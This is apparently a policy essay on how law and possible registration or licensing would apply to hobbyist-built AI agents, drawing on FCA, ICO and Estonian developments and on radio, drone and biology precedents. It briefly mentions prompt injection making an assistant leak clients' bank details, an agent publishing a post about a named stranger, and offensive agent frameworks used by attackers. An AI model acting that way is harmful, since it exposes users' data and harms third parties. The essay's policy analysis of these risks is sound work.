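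The FCA applied this to agents on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), its guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a business may need permission once its agent goes beyond giving information and begins to act, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. Calling the business a technology provider does not remove that need.

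*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions. The friends' agent probably involves at least two of these, since it starts payments and introduces customers to lenders. Their product could also start out legal and become illegal later. For example, if the first version only showed customers their spending, an update that let the agent move money might need a new permission.

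The bookkeeper needs no permission to let an agent manage her own money, because she isn't providing a service to anyone. If she started using it to arrange insurance for clients for a fee, she would have to check whether she needed permission. Publishing the code of a finance agent that other people run on their own accounts is also hard to describe as a financial service, though hosting the agent for them would be much closer to one.

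The FCA's guidance may still affect people who need no authorisation. Albu reports that the regulator asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an AI agent at all. If the bookkeeper's bank decides not to, her assistant will no longer be able to order payments through it, without any rule applying to her.

The boundary may also move, because the FCA plans to review the limits of what it regulates within three to six months. This is according to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman of an FCA report on AI in retail finance. The report came out in July 2026, so the review should be finished by about January 2027. Until then, the friends can use the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test agents.

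The FCA had already issued two documents on personal agents, meaning agents that act for individual consumers, with Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators. The four cooperate through a forum called the DRCF. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), describes how existing law applies to such agents. In a letter published on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they told ministers what they expect of firms bringing these products to market.

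Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the letter as a warning to the big technology companies to talk to regulators "early and openly", and quotes its complaint that some firms had not done so. That reading is plausible, because four regulators could hardly hold early talks with every hobbyist. But the underlying consumer law binds a small company that sells a personal agent as much as it binds Meta. Loosemore also points out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. A builder whose agent fills in tax forms therefore has little official guidance on whether that is acceptable.

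American financial law similarly requires a person who advises others about securities, as a business and for pay, to register in general with the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state. States also license businesses that transmit money. These rules could cover the friends, depending on what their agent advises and whether they handle customers' money. The rules would not cover the bookkeeper's private use, and the adviser rule generally would not cover the engineer, who charges nothing.

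### Handling personal data

Data protection law is the law most likely to apply to builders who never thought of themselves as regulated. In the EU and Britain, its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A controller can be any size, including a single individual, but the law exempts purely personal or household activity.

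The EU's highest court interpreted that exemption narrowly in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had used her home computer to make web pages with details about her colleagues, including one's injured foot. The court decided that the exemption did not cover her because anyone on the internet could read the pages. By the same reasoning, the exemption would probably not cover an operator whose agent, like MJ Rathbun, published a post about a named stranger.

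The bookkeeper can rely on the exemption for her own messages but not for her clients' letters. She needs a lawful reason to let the assistant read them, must tell clients what happens to their data, and needs suitable terms with the model provider that receives it. If a hostile email makes the assistant leak bank details, she normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. She already had these duties as a bookkeeper, but the assistant makes them much easier to breach.

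The engineer does not see the data that clubs process with his code, so each club is the controller of its own members' data. This changes if his software sends him usage records that identify people. The friends hold customers' bank details on their own servers and have the full set of duties. Whether they are the controller or only process data on a customer's instructions is harder to say when the agent itself chooses which data to fetch. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists this question among the new risks in its report on agents. The regulator also warns that people may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks.

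On 8 October 2026 the regulator asked developers, deployers and experts to submit evidence by 20 November on how they deal with such problems. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document on six themes, including security, transparency and automated decisions. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code, which the regulator takes into account when it enforces the law.

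The evidence the ICO asked for suggests what a careful builder may later have to show. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists logs that reveal tampering, six-part identifiers for agents, and separation between sessions, which keeps one person's data out of another's conversation. Few home-built agents could supply these. According to IMDA's description in May, OpenClaw's log was lost when the computer restarted.

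The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy law applies to a business if it has revenue above roughly $26 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earns half its revenue from selling or sharing data. It would therefore not cover the bookkeeper or the engineer, and it would not cover the friends until they had many customers. China's personal information law is closer to Europe's and also exempts personal and family affairs.

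### Causing damage

All three builders can face a claim, for example in negligence, if they cause harm, regardless of the laws on AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

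The directive will make the friends liable as manufacturers for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, which their customers would fear most. A customer can use the directive if the agent deletes her family photographs, but if it moves her rent money to the wrong account, she will need to rely on her contract, payment law or negligence. The directive excludes free software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover the engineer. It also does not cover the bookkeeper, who has not supplied a product to anyone.

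In the United States, a September 2026 ruling affects operators more than builders. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the person who directs an agent into a password-protected website is the one responsible for that access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). Under this ruling, the bookkeeper is responsible when she sends her assistant into such a website, and the friends' customers may be responsible when they do the same with their agents. The ruling protects people who publish or sell agents from one kind of claim, but it leaves customers responsible for software they can't inspect.

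A California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy. The law group suing OpenAI relied on this law, which has no size threshold. An independent builder sued there could still argue that she took reasonable care, but not that the agent alone was at fault.

### What applies to whom, and who could enforce it

The table leaves out ordinary negligence claims, which injured people could bring in any of these places.

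| | Bookkeeper: private use | Engineer: free code | Two friends: paid finance agent | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Data protection for clients' letters; few or no AI Act duties | Probably nothing while the project is non-commercial | AI Act transparency, data protection, financial licensing, product liability | National AI, data and financial authorities; injured customers |
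| UK | Data protection for clients' letters | Probably nothing | Data protection, consumer law and probably FCA authorisation | ICO, FCA, the competition authority; injured customers |
| US | Responsibility for the sites her agent enters, at least in western states | Very little | Consumer law; possibly registration as an adviser or a money-transmission licence | Federal Trade Commission, financial regulators, state attorneys general |
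| China | Data protection for clients' letters | Little, unless he runs it as a public service | 2023 rules on AI services, data protection, financial rules | Internet regulator and financial regulators |

The friends have duties everywhere, and authorities can find them easily because they have a registered company, customers and a bank account. The engineer has the fewest duties, although his code may end up in more agents than the other two will run. The bookkeeper's main duties come from her clients' data and would be much the same if she had bought the assistant instead of building it.

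None of these duties depends on how capable the harness is. In most of these places, a hobbyist could publish a free harness that makes open-weight models much better at breaking into computers without having to tell any authority beforehand. Criminal law could apply if the author meant the harness for break-ins or knew that a buyer did. If the author was merely careless, the authorities would probably get in touch only after somebody had used it.

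Regulators also have limited time and have mostly spent it on large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose 11 model developers for supervision, partly based on their share of the British market, and has secured changes from ten of them. Its enquiries about agents went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. For the bookkeeper, enforcement would most likely begin with a client's complaint, and the client would first have to learn that an AI had been reading the letters.

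## Registering or licensing builders, and how it went with other amateurs

If an agent insults a stranger online, the stranger may have no way to find out whose it is. A register of builders or agents would let an authority look this up. Licensing would also keep some people from releasing agents. Governments have faced similar choices with radio amateurs, drone hobbyists and people who do genetic engineering outside universities and companies, so there is some evidence of when such measures work.

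### What each measure is for

Cars come under four controls. The state keeps the owner's name and address, the car carries a numbered plate, the driver passes a test, and an authority approves each model before dealers can sell it. The table applies the same controls to the bookkeeper and her assistant.

| Measure | What she would have to do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a person | Give an authority her name and address | Tracing |
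| Registering an agent | Get a number for the assistant, which it shows to others | Tracing a particular action |
| Licensing a person | Pass a test before releasing any agent, and keep to the rules afterwards | A minimum of competence, and exclusion of people who fall short |
| Approving a product | Submit the assistant to an examiner, perhaps again after each change | Exclusion of unsafe agents |

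Registration requires no skill and excludes nobody. But it doesn't help a person harmed by an agent trace the builder if that person can't see a registration number. If a bookkeeper is registered but her AI assistant's emails contain nothing that points to her entry, a stranger who receives one can't use the registry to find her.

Approval, like the proposed autonomy certificates, applies to the agent regardless of who built it. A licence or an approval is useful against an attacker only if somebody can stop him from continuing without it.

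### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is preparing a register for people who use AI agents. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", which would let an AI act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. For example, an owner could restrict an agent to viewing data or cap the payments it can make, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

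In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gives his personal view of how this might work. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registries use to file records. The code is not secret, but it is useless to anyone else without the owner's ID card or phone and the passcodes. When an accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in under her own code, and the tax system has a record of what the company has allowed her to do. An agent doing the same job logs in as its owner, so the system can't tell the two apart.

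Under the design Ilves describes, each person could request a second code for their machines. It would have the same format as the first but probably start with a 9, and it would be kept in a separate register. Permissions would attach to this code, which could cover many agents. The scheme would therefore register people rather than agents, despite headlines about legal rights for bots.

If the bookkeeper lived in Estonia, she could allow the code to view her insurance policy but not to cancel it. An insurer that checked the code would then refuse a cancellation even if the permissions file on her laptop was wrong. This would be a gain, because few precautions available to a home builder work when her own software fails.

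The draft law is narrower than the original plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says that the first stage no longer includes companies and that each individual may register one agent. It is unclear how this fits with Ilves's description. If the limit means one program per person, an owner with two agents has to leave one unregistered. If it means one code for all of a person's agents, the register can't show which one caused a problem.

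The ministry allowed 12 days for comments, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the business paper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory, and potentially dangerous if adopted unchanged. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, though the State Chancellery had.

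Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. Suppose the bookkeeper now approves bank payments with her card and a PIN. If her assistant can approve them with a key stored on her laptop, a thief who copies the key no longer needs the card. Ansper also warned, according to Daily Baltic, that weak agents with broad authority could lower security overall.

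Ansper's remedy would deal with stolen keys but not with prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant would log in with its genuine code. Only the limits attached to that code would contain the damage. The state's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on how public services could check an agent's permissions and keep evidence of its actions. Its project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028, so people may be able to register codes well before services have a tested way to check them.

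Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), supporters call it a bold step and critics call it a publicity stunt. The code is meant to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to tie an agent's actions to a particular person. Parliament does not appear to have voted on the bill yet.

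Even if it passes, the code will not show whether the bookkeeper built her assistant well. It will also matter only where somebody asks for it. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to stay anonymous and used GitHub, which has no reason to demand an Estonian code.

### Amateur radio

The amateur radio licence is the closest precedent for licensing builders, because many amateurs make their own transmitters. In the early 1900s any American could transmit on any wavelength, and amateurs sometimes drowned out naval and commercial messages. The Radio Act of 1912 required amateurs to get licences and confined them to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which most experts then considered nearly worthless.

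The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now requires a beginner to answer 26 of 35 multiple-choice questions correctly to get an amateur radio license. The questions come from a published list, and volunteers run the exams. The new amateur receives a call sign, which anyone can use to look up her name. She has to transmit it at least every ten minutes during a conversation and again at the end, and she may not encode messages to hide their meaning.

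In return, she may build and use a transmitter without getting it approved. Companies generally need FCC approval for transmitters they sell to the public, such as Wi-Fi routers. The rules therefore require either a competent person or an approved product. Under a similar rule for agents, beginners could use a harness with approved default settings, while people who wanted to write their own would first take a test.

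About three quarters of a million Americans hold an amateur licence. There is no good figure for how many break the rules, but violations are hard to hide. Other amateurs can hear an offender and locate the transmitter by comparing the signal's direction from several places. Some volunteers monitor the bands under a formal agreement with the FCC and report what they find. A licence doesn't guarantee good conduct, though. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur who had transmitted on firefighters' frequencies during a wildfire in Idaho.

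Citizens band radio (CB), a short-range service open to everybody, required a licence but no exam. When it became a craze in the 1970s, millions of Americans bought sets, and many operated without a licence or used nicknames instead of their call signs. The FCC couldn't keep up and abolished individual CB licences in 1983. Amateur radio operators used the same kind of technology under the same regulator, but they had studied for their licences and could lose them, whereas CB users had almost nothing to lose by ignoring the rule. Most people who install an agent and edit a page of instructions are probably more like CB users.

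The exam itself would take little time to run. If three volunteers spend two hours testing 20 people, they spend 0.3 hours per candidate. Testing 10,000 builders would then take 3,000 hours, compared with 400,000 hours for a week-long review of one agent from each.

It is less certain that the exam would prevent much harm. Studying for it could teach a beginner about prompt injection, but the operators behind the gym booking, the 500 text messages and the attack on Scott Shambaugh would probably have passed. The FCC's question lists also stay in use for about four years, and a list about agents would be out of date long before that.

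### Recreational drones

In December 2015 America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required owners to register any drone weighing more than 250 grams. Registration cost $5, and the owner had to mark her number on each drone. The threshold came from a task force of manufacturers, retailers, pilots and other interested groups, which estimated how often a falling drone of that weight would kill someone in a crowded area. It assumed the following:

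- 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.0039 per square metre
- 0.02 square metres per person that the drone could hit, about the size of a head seen from above
- a 20% chance that the person is outdoors and unprotected
- a 30% chance that the blow is fatal
- one crash per 100 hours of flight.

0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is about one death in 20 million hours. Several of the inputs are guesses, but an owner can check whether she is over the weight threshold with a kitchen scale. Agents have no equivalent single measurement. The length of a harness doesn't indicate how much damage it can do, so a threshold would have to be based on what the agent is allowed to do, such as moving money or writing to strangers, and the owner would have to check it again after every edit.

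John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, challenged the drone registration rule under a 2012 law that said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". In May 2017, a federal appeals court agreed with him in *Taylor v. Huerta* and struck down the registration requirement for recreational drones. More than 800,000 people had registered by then. Congress restored the requirement that December in a defence law, and in 2018 it ordered a knowledge test as well.

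The test is free and online. It explains each wrong answer and lets the candidate try again, so nobody fails. It works as a short lesson rather than a way to exclude people, and a course for agent builders could use the same format at little cost.

Remote identification is more useful for tracing drones. Drones that need registration must now broadcast an identification number, their position, and either the controller's position or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. Manufacturers build the transmitter into most new drones, so a typical owner complies without doing anything. People who build their own drones must attach a separate device or fly at an approved site.

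The effect of drone registration is hard to judge. The FAA counted 874 reported drone sightings by pilots and others between February and September 2015, and 1,274 in the same months of 2016, the first year of registration. Reports rose 46%, but drones were also becoming more popular, and nobody confirmed most of the sightings. The increase therefore doesn't show that registration failed, though the figures give no sign that it made flying safer. The number of registrations doesn't measure compliance either, because the FAA doesn't know how many owners didn't register.

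Tracing also depends on people knowing how to use the information. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that police forces it spoke to knew little about remote identification or how to use it in investigations. Estonia could have the same problem if a gym or an insurer receives an agent code and doesn't know what to do with it.

Registration also fails to identify people who are determined to hide. Drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for long periods in December 2018 and disrupted about 1,000 flights, but police never identified a pilot. Britain introduced compulsory registration the following year, but someone who meant to close an airport would have been unlikely to register.

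### Community biology

Community biologists work with DNA and microbes outside universities and companies, some for education and some to make art or test an idea. Unlike radio amateurs, they do not need a personal licence in the United States. In 2011, groups in Europe and North America wrote short voluntary codes of ethics that included openness, safety and peaceful purposes.

Contact with the authorities had started badly. In 2004 the FBI investigated the artist Steve Kurtz as a suspected bioterrorist after police saw laboratory equipment at his home. Prosecutors later charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained harmless bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The FBI then changed its approach by sending staff to meet community groups, and in 2012 it invited biologists from several countries to a meeting in California. Group members got a named person to call with concerns,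 and the FBI got to know people it might otherwise have treated as suspects. Some biologists disliked the arrangement because the people offering help could also be gathering intelligence.

Shared laboratories probably matter more than the codes. Genspace, which opened in New York in 2010, gave members equipment, safety training and colleagues who could see what they were doing. In *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (2013), Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet surveyed about 300 practitioners and found that only 8% worked exclusively in home laboratories. People joined shared laboratories because they were cheaper and better than working at home, and joining meant accepting the safety rules. The survey relied on volunteers, who may have been more sociable than other practitioners.

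Not everyone followed the norms. In 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with gene-editing material in front of an audience, and within weeks the American drug regulator warned that selling such treatments for home use was illegal. Earlier that year, German authorities had found disease-causing bacteria in gene-editing kits from Zayner's company. Germany requires a permit or notification for a genetic engineering facility, and its authorities warned buyers that they could be fined up to €50,000 for using the kits outside one.

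No community biologist is known to have caused an outbreak or serious harm to the public. This is weak evidence that the voluntary approach works, because there are few practitioners and most of their experiments are simple. Many projects also need materials from companies, which adds a safeguard. The main makers of synthetic DNA belong to a consortium whose members agree to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying, so they can refuse an order whether or not the customer is ethical.

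### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Each scheme had help from circumstances that agents only partly share.

| What helped | Radio | Drones | Community biology | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce shared resource | Frequencies | Airspace near airports | Little | Little, apart from other people's time |
| Something others can see | The signal | The aircraft and its broadcast | The shared laboratory | Only what the agent or its accounts reveal |
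| A physical supply point | Few limits on parts | Manufacturers | DNA suppliers | None for software that people download |
| A community that wanted rules | Yes, after early resistance | Divided | Mostly | Some builders, with no common organisation |

Radio amateurs had a strong reason to support licensing, because they shared frequencies that careless newcomers could make useless for everyone. A badly built agent seldom harms other builders directly. The nearest equivalent to a shared frequency is the attention of open-source maintainers, who already struggle with the number of AI-written reports they receive. Unlike radio amateurs, who can't shut out a troublesome transmitter, maintainers can block a troublesome account, but its owner can return under another name. Some maintainers might welcome a code that prevented this.

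An agent can also run anywhere. Radio signals cross borders too, but the transmitter stays in one country, and governments agree by treaty on who may use which frequencies. The bookkeeper could run her assistant on a rented server abroad, and her brother could copy it in seconds without her knowledge. If she had registered hers, his copy might show her registration number too. If he changed the code, a stranger could learn little about his version from a licence based on her competence or an approval of her version.

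Making agents identifiable would be easier. Frameworks could add an identification number to every message by default, much as drone manufacturers build in an identifying signal, and ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests. A default number would cover careless owners who never change the setting. But anyone could remove the feature from an open-source framework, and an agent that pretends to be a person is much harder to spot than a drone without a signal.

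A model provider could ask for a licence before letting a customer run an agent. But the provider can't always tell an agent from other software, and the check would push people who object towards open-weight models, which they can run without a provider to check for a licence. Licensing the publication of agent code would face a further obstacle in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to put encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Rules on running an agent against other people's accounts would be easier to defend.

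Banks, insurers and public services can refuse to deal with an agent, which gives them some of the control that DNA suppliers have. They could ask for a code before an agent moves money or cancels a policy, wherever the agent runs and whoever built it. Owners would then have a reason to register, because the code would give their agents access to services they couldn't otherwise use, much as a radio licence gives access to frequencies. Estonia's plan has this advantage over a general register of builders, but it works only where services check for the code. An unregistered agent could still email strangers as easily as a registered one.

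## The argument for oversight before serious harm occurs

The known accidents with independently built agents have been minor, so anyone who wants oversight now has to argue from harm that has not happened yet. The argument has five premises:

1. When there are many builders, an accident that is rare for each of them becomes likely for somebody.
2. When each person decides alone whether to release something, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.
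3. Builders do not bear the full cost of the harm they do to others.
4. Habits are easier to shape while a community is young.
5. The danger is growing.

The argument can still hold if one of these premises is false. The premise about habits is a reason to act soon, but only if another premise gives a reason to act at all.

### 1. Many builders make a rare accident likely

Let *p* be the chance that one builder's agent causes a serious accident in a given year. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. Suppose the accidents are independent, so that one builder's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* builders get through the year safely is then 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

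1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p*. If it is 1 in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 builders cause at least one serious accident in a year is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. The table shows the chance for larger numbers of builders and for a *p* half as large.

| Builders | Yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 each | Yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% |
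| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

A course or a safer default setting that halved each builder's risk would clearly lower the chance of at least one accident among 100,000 builders. Among a million, an accident would still be almost certain, but the expected number of accidents, *n* × *p*, would fall from ten a year to five. The expected number is therefore a better guide than the chance of at least one.

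Builders' accident risks are correlated because many builders use the same few models and frameworks. Simons and colleagues call prompt injection an architectural problem for agents built on language models, so it affects nearly all of them. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in a shared framework, and that the flaw then causes a serious accident for one builder in 1,000. Each builder's risk is still 1 in 100,000. But among 100,000 builders, the chance of any accident that year is about 1%, compared with 63% if accidents were independent. If attackers do find the flaw, about 100 builders have accidents in the same year. The expected number of accidents is one a year in both cases. A shared framework makes years without accidents more common and bad years much worse, so several years without a serious accident would be less reassuring than they seem.

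Some builders are also riskier than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 are reckless, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and the other 99,000 together add the same amount of risk. The chance of at least one accident stays at 63%. But if the reckless builders could be identified, halving their risk would reduce the total risk as much as halving the risk of the other 99,000.

One objection is that the same calculation would justify licensing home cooks. Among the millions of people who cook at home, somebody burns down a house every year, yet no country requires a license to cook at home. Oversight therefore needs more justification than the likelihood that something will go wrong somewhere.

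Supporters of oversight can reply by comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it. If a serious accident costs $10 million, and 100,000 builders together cause one a year on average, halving their risk saves $5 million a year, or $50 per builder. That might pay for an hour's practice with hostile emails, but not for a week-long expert review at $4,000. If the accident costs $1 billion, the saving is $5,000 per builder, which would justify the review if there were enough reviewers. The case for oversight therefore depends at least as much on how bad an accident could be as on the number of builders.

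### 2. The most optimistic person decides for everybody

If one person publishes a harness that makes open-weight models much better at breaking into computers, others will copy it, and it will no longer help that everyone else with the same idea kept it private. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one person can act alone in this way, people will act too often even if they care only about the common good, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

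In their model, each person estimates how much good an action would do, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose that publishing the harness would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly judge it beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. The average of their estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but publication depends on the highest estimate.

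Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of land.

The unilateralist's curse applies when any one person can act alone, the effect on others is the same whoever acts, and each person relies on her own judgement. Publishing a dangerous harness meets these conditions, but a bookkeeper connecting an assistant to a mailbox does not, because her decision mainly puts her own clients at risk and a more cautious bookkeeper still protects hers. Most of what independent builders do resembles the bookkeeper's case, so this premise covers only a small part of their work, though possibly the most dangerous.

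An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, points out that the result depends on people ignoring each other's decisions. A more thoughtful builder would notice that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others may all have judged the design harmful, and she has probably missed something. In the essay's example, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time. If they all reason this way, a person who thinks publication would be good goes ahead only about 15% of the time.

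On those figures, a harmful design gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their first impression. Careful reasoning therefore weakens the curse without removing it. If the same 15 people took a majority vote, they would publish a harmful design less than 2% of the time. Careful reasoning also requires a builder to know roughly how many others have had the same idea, and someone working alone at home usually can't find out.

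Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that acting without others' agreement has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum essay, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the pressure to conform varies by field. It seems weak among agent builders, since competitions pay them to publish and strangers reward them with stars on GitHub.

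Builders could deal with the unilateralist's curse without government involvement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They discussed its safety at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing. A builder with a dangerous design could similarly show it in private to several qualified people and accept the majority's view. This would be harder to organise than the microbiologists' pause, because independent builders have no common organisation and many work alone.

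### 3. Builders do not bear the full cost of harm to others

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes a common pattern in which a new technology benefits particular people immediately but harms many others later. Economists call harm to outsiders an external cost. People who ignore such costs will take too few precautions, even if they judge their own interests correctly.

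Suppose the bookkeeper is deciding whether to approve each web form before her assistant submits it. This would take her ten minutes a week, or almost nine hours a year, which is worth $260 at $30 an hour. It would prevent an average yearly loss of $50 to her and $500 to her clients and other people. The precaution is worthwhile for everyone taken together, but if she counts only her own losses, she will skip it.

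Negligence law is meant to correct this by making her pay for what other people lose. If she expected to pay the whole $500, she would check the forms. But some victims never find out what happened, others can't identify the builder, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If she expects to pay only a tenth of the $500, or $50, she will still skip the check. The law also can't make her pay more than she has. If her assistant caused a loss of $10 million and she owned $100,000, her victims would bear 99% of the loss even if they won in court.

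A harder objection is that builders don't receive the full benefit of their work either. The retired engineer earns nothing from the agent he publishes for sports clubs, though hundreds of clubs may save time with it. If complying with a new rule takes him a weekend, he may give up the project, and the clubs will lose more than he does. Someone who considers only the harm to others will favour rules that are too strict.

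This is a good reason not to charge people for giving useful code away, but the bookkeeper's missing check is still wasteful. Oversight could apply to actions that endanger other people instead of to publishing code. For example, a bank could require insurance before an agent moves clients' money, and the insurer could charge less if a person approves each payment. The bookkeeper would then save money by protecting her clients. Training alone might not change her decision, because she may already understand the danger.

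### 4. Habits are easier to shape while a community is young

New builders copy the examples they find. If a popular template restricts an agent's email to known addresses, thousands of later agents will probably have the same restriction. If the template allows everything, people will build programs and routines that depend on that access, and adding restrictions later will break them. Small conventions already spread this way. OpenAI's Codex, for example, adopted names from Anthropic's Claude Code within a few months.

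In 1980, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the difficulty with acting early: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. People who favour early oversight often cite only this second half of Collingridge's dilemma and leave out that early regulators know the least about what their rules should prevent. An official who wrote rules for home-built agents in October 2025 would have known nothing about OpenClaw's plug-in marketplace or Moltbook.

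*Social Control of Technological Risks* offers the partial answer that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. Regulators could limit the pollution from a new industrial process because they already understood the chemicals it released. Much the same seems true of agents. In February 2026, CSET researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer described OpenClaw's security problems as fairly classic ones (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). An owner gives a program more authority than she realises, and an attacker takes advantage. Advising against that doesn't require knowing what agents will look like in 2030.

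However, the law review article also lists AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term covers so many different things. A rule about "AI agents" could easily restrict harmless programs and miss dangerous ones. The article attributes the safety of aviation and nuclear power partly to competent organisations running a fairly small number of standardised or closely monitored systems. Home-built agents lack these conditions, so even a regulator who understood the risks would have trouble reducing them.

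Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, whose mistakes people can discover and fix quickly. They argue that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect much of this advice. A default setting fits the advice much better than a licensing authority does. The OpenClaw foundation can reverse a bad default in its next version, whereas a licensing authority needs a law, staff and examinations before anyone can find out whether it works.

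Shea-Blymyer saw an advantage in letting hobbyists experiment before large companies adopted such agents, because everyone would learn from the failures. This is a serious argument for waiting, but it depends on someone recording the failures. If an owner's log disappears when she restarts her computer, nobody learns much from her accident. Incident reports would give early regulators some of the knowledge they lack, and regulators could easily stop asking for them if they turned out to be useless.

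### 5. The danger is growing

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These are harnesses that let agents look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Their developers originally meant them for red teaming, in which defenders test a system by attacking it. The NCSC said Artex was attracting the most attention, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers run these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to rented ones.

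The increase in attacks seems to have come quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive was still warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The size of the increase is harder to judge. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security companies are struggling to keep up, though not all agree.

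The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that their tools could do only what a typical attacker could already do. The tools are faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also easy to detect for now, because they make so many attempts. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

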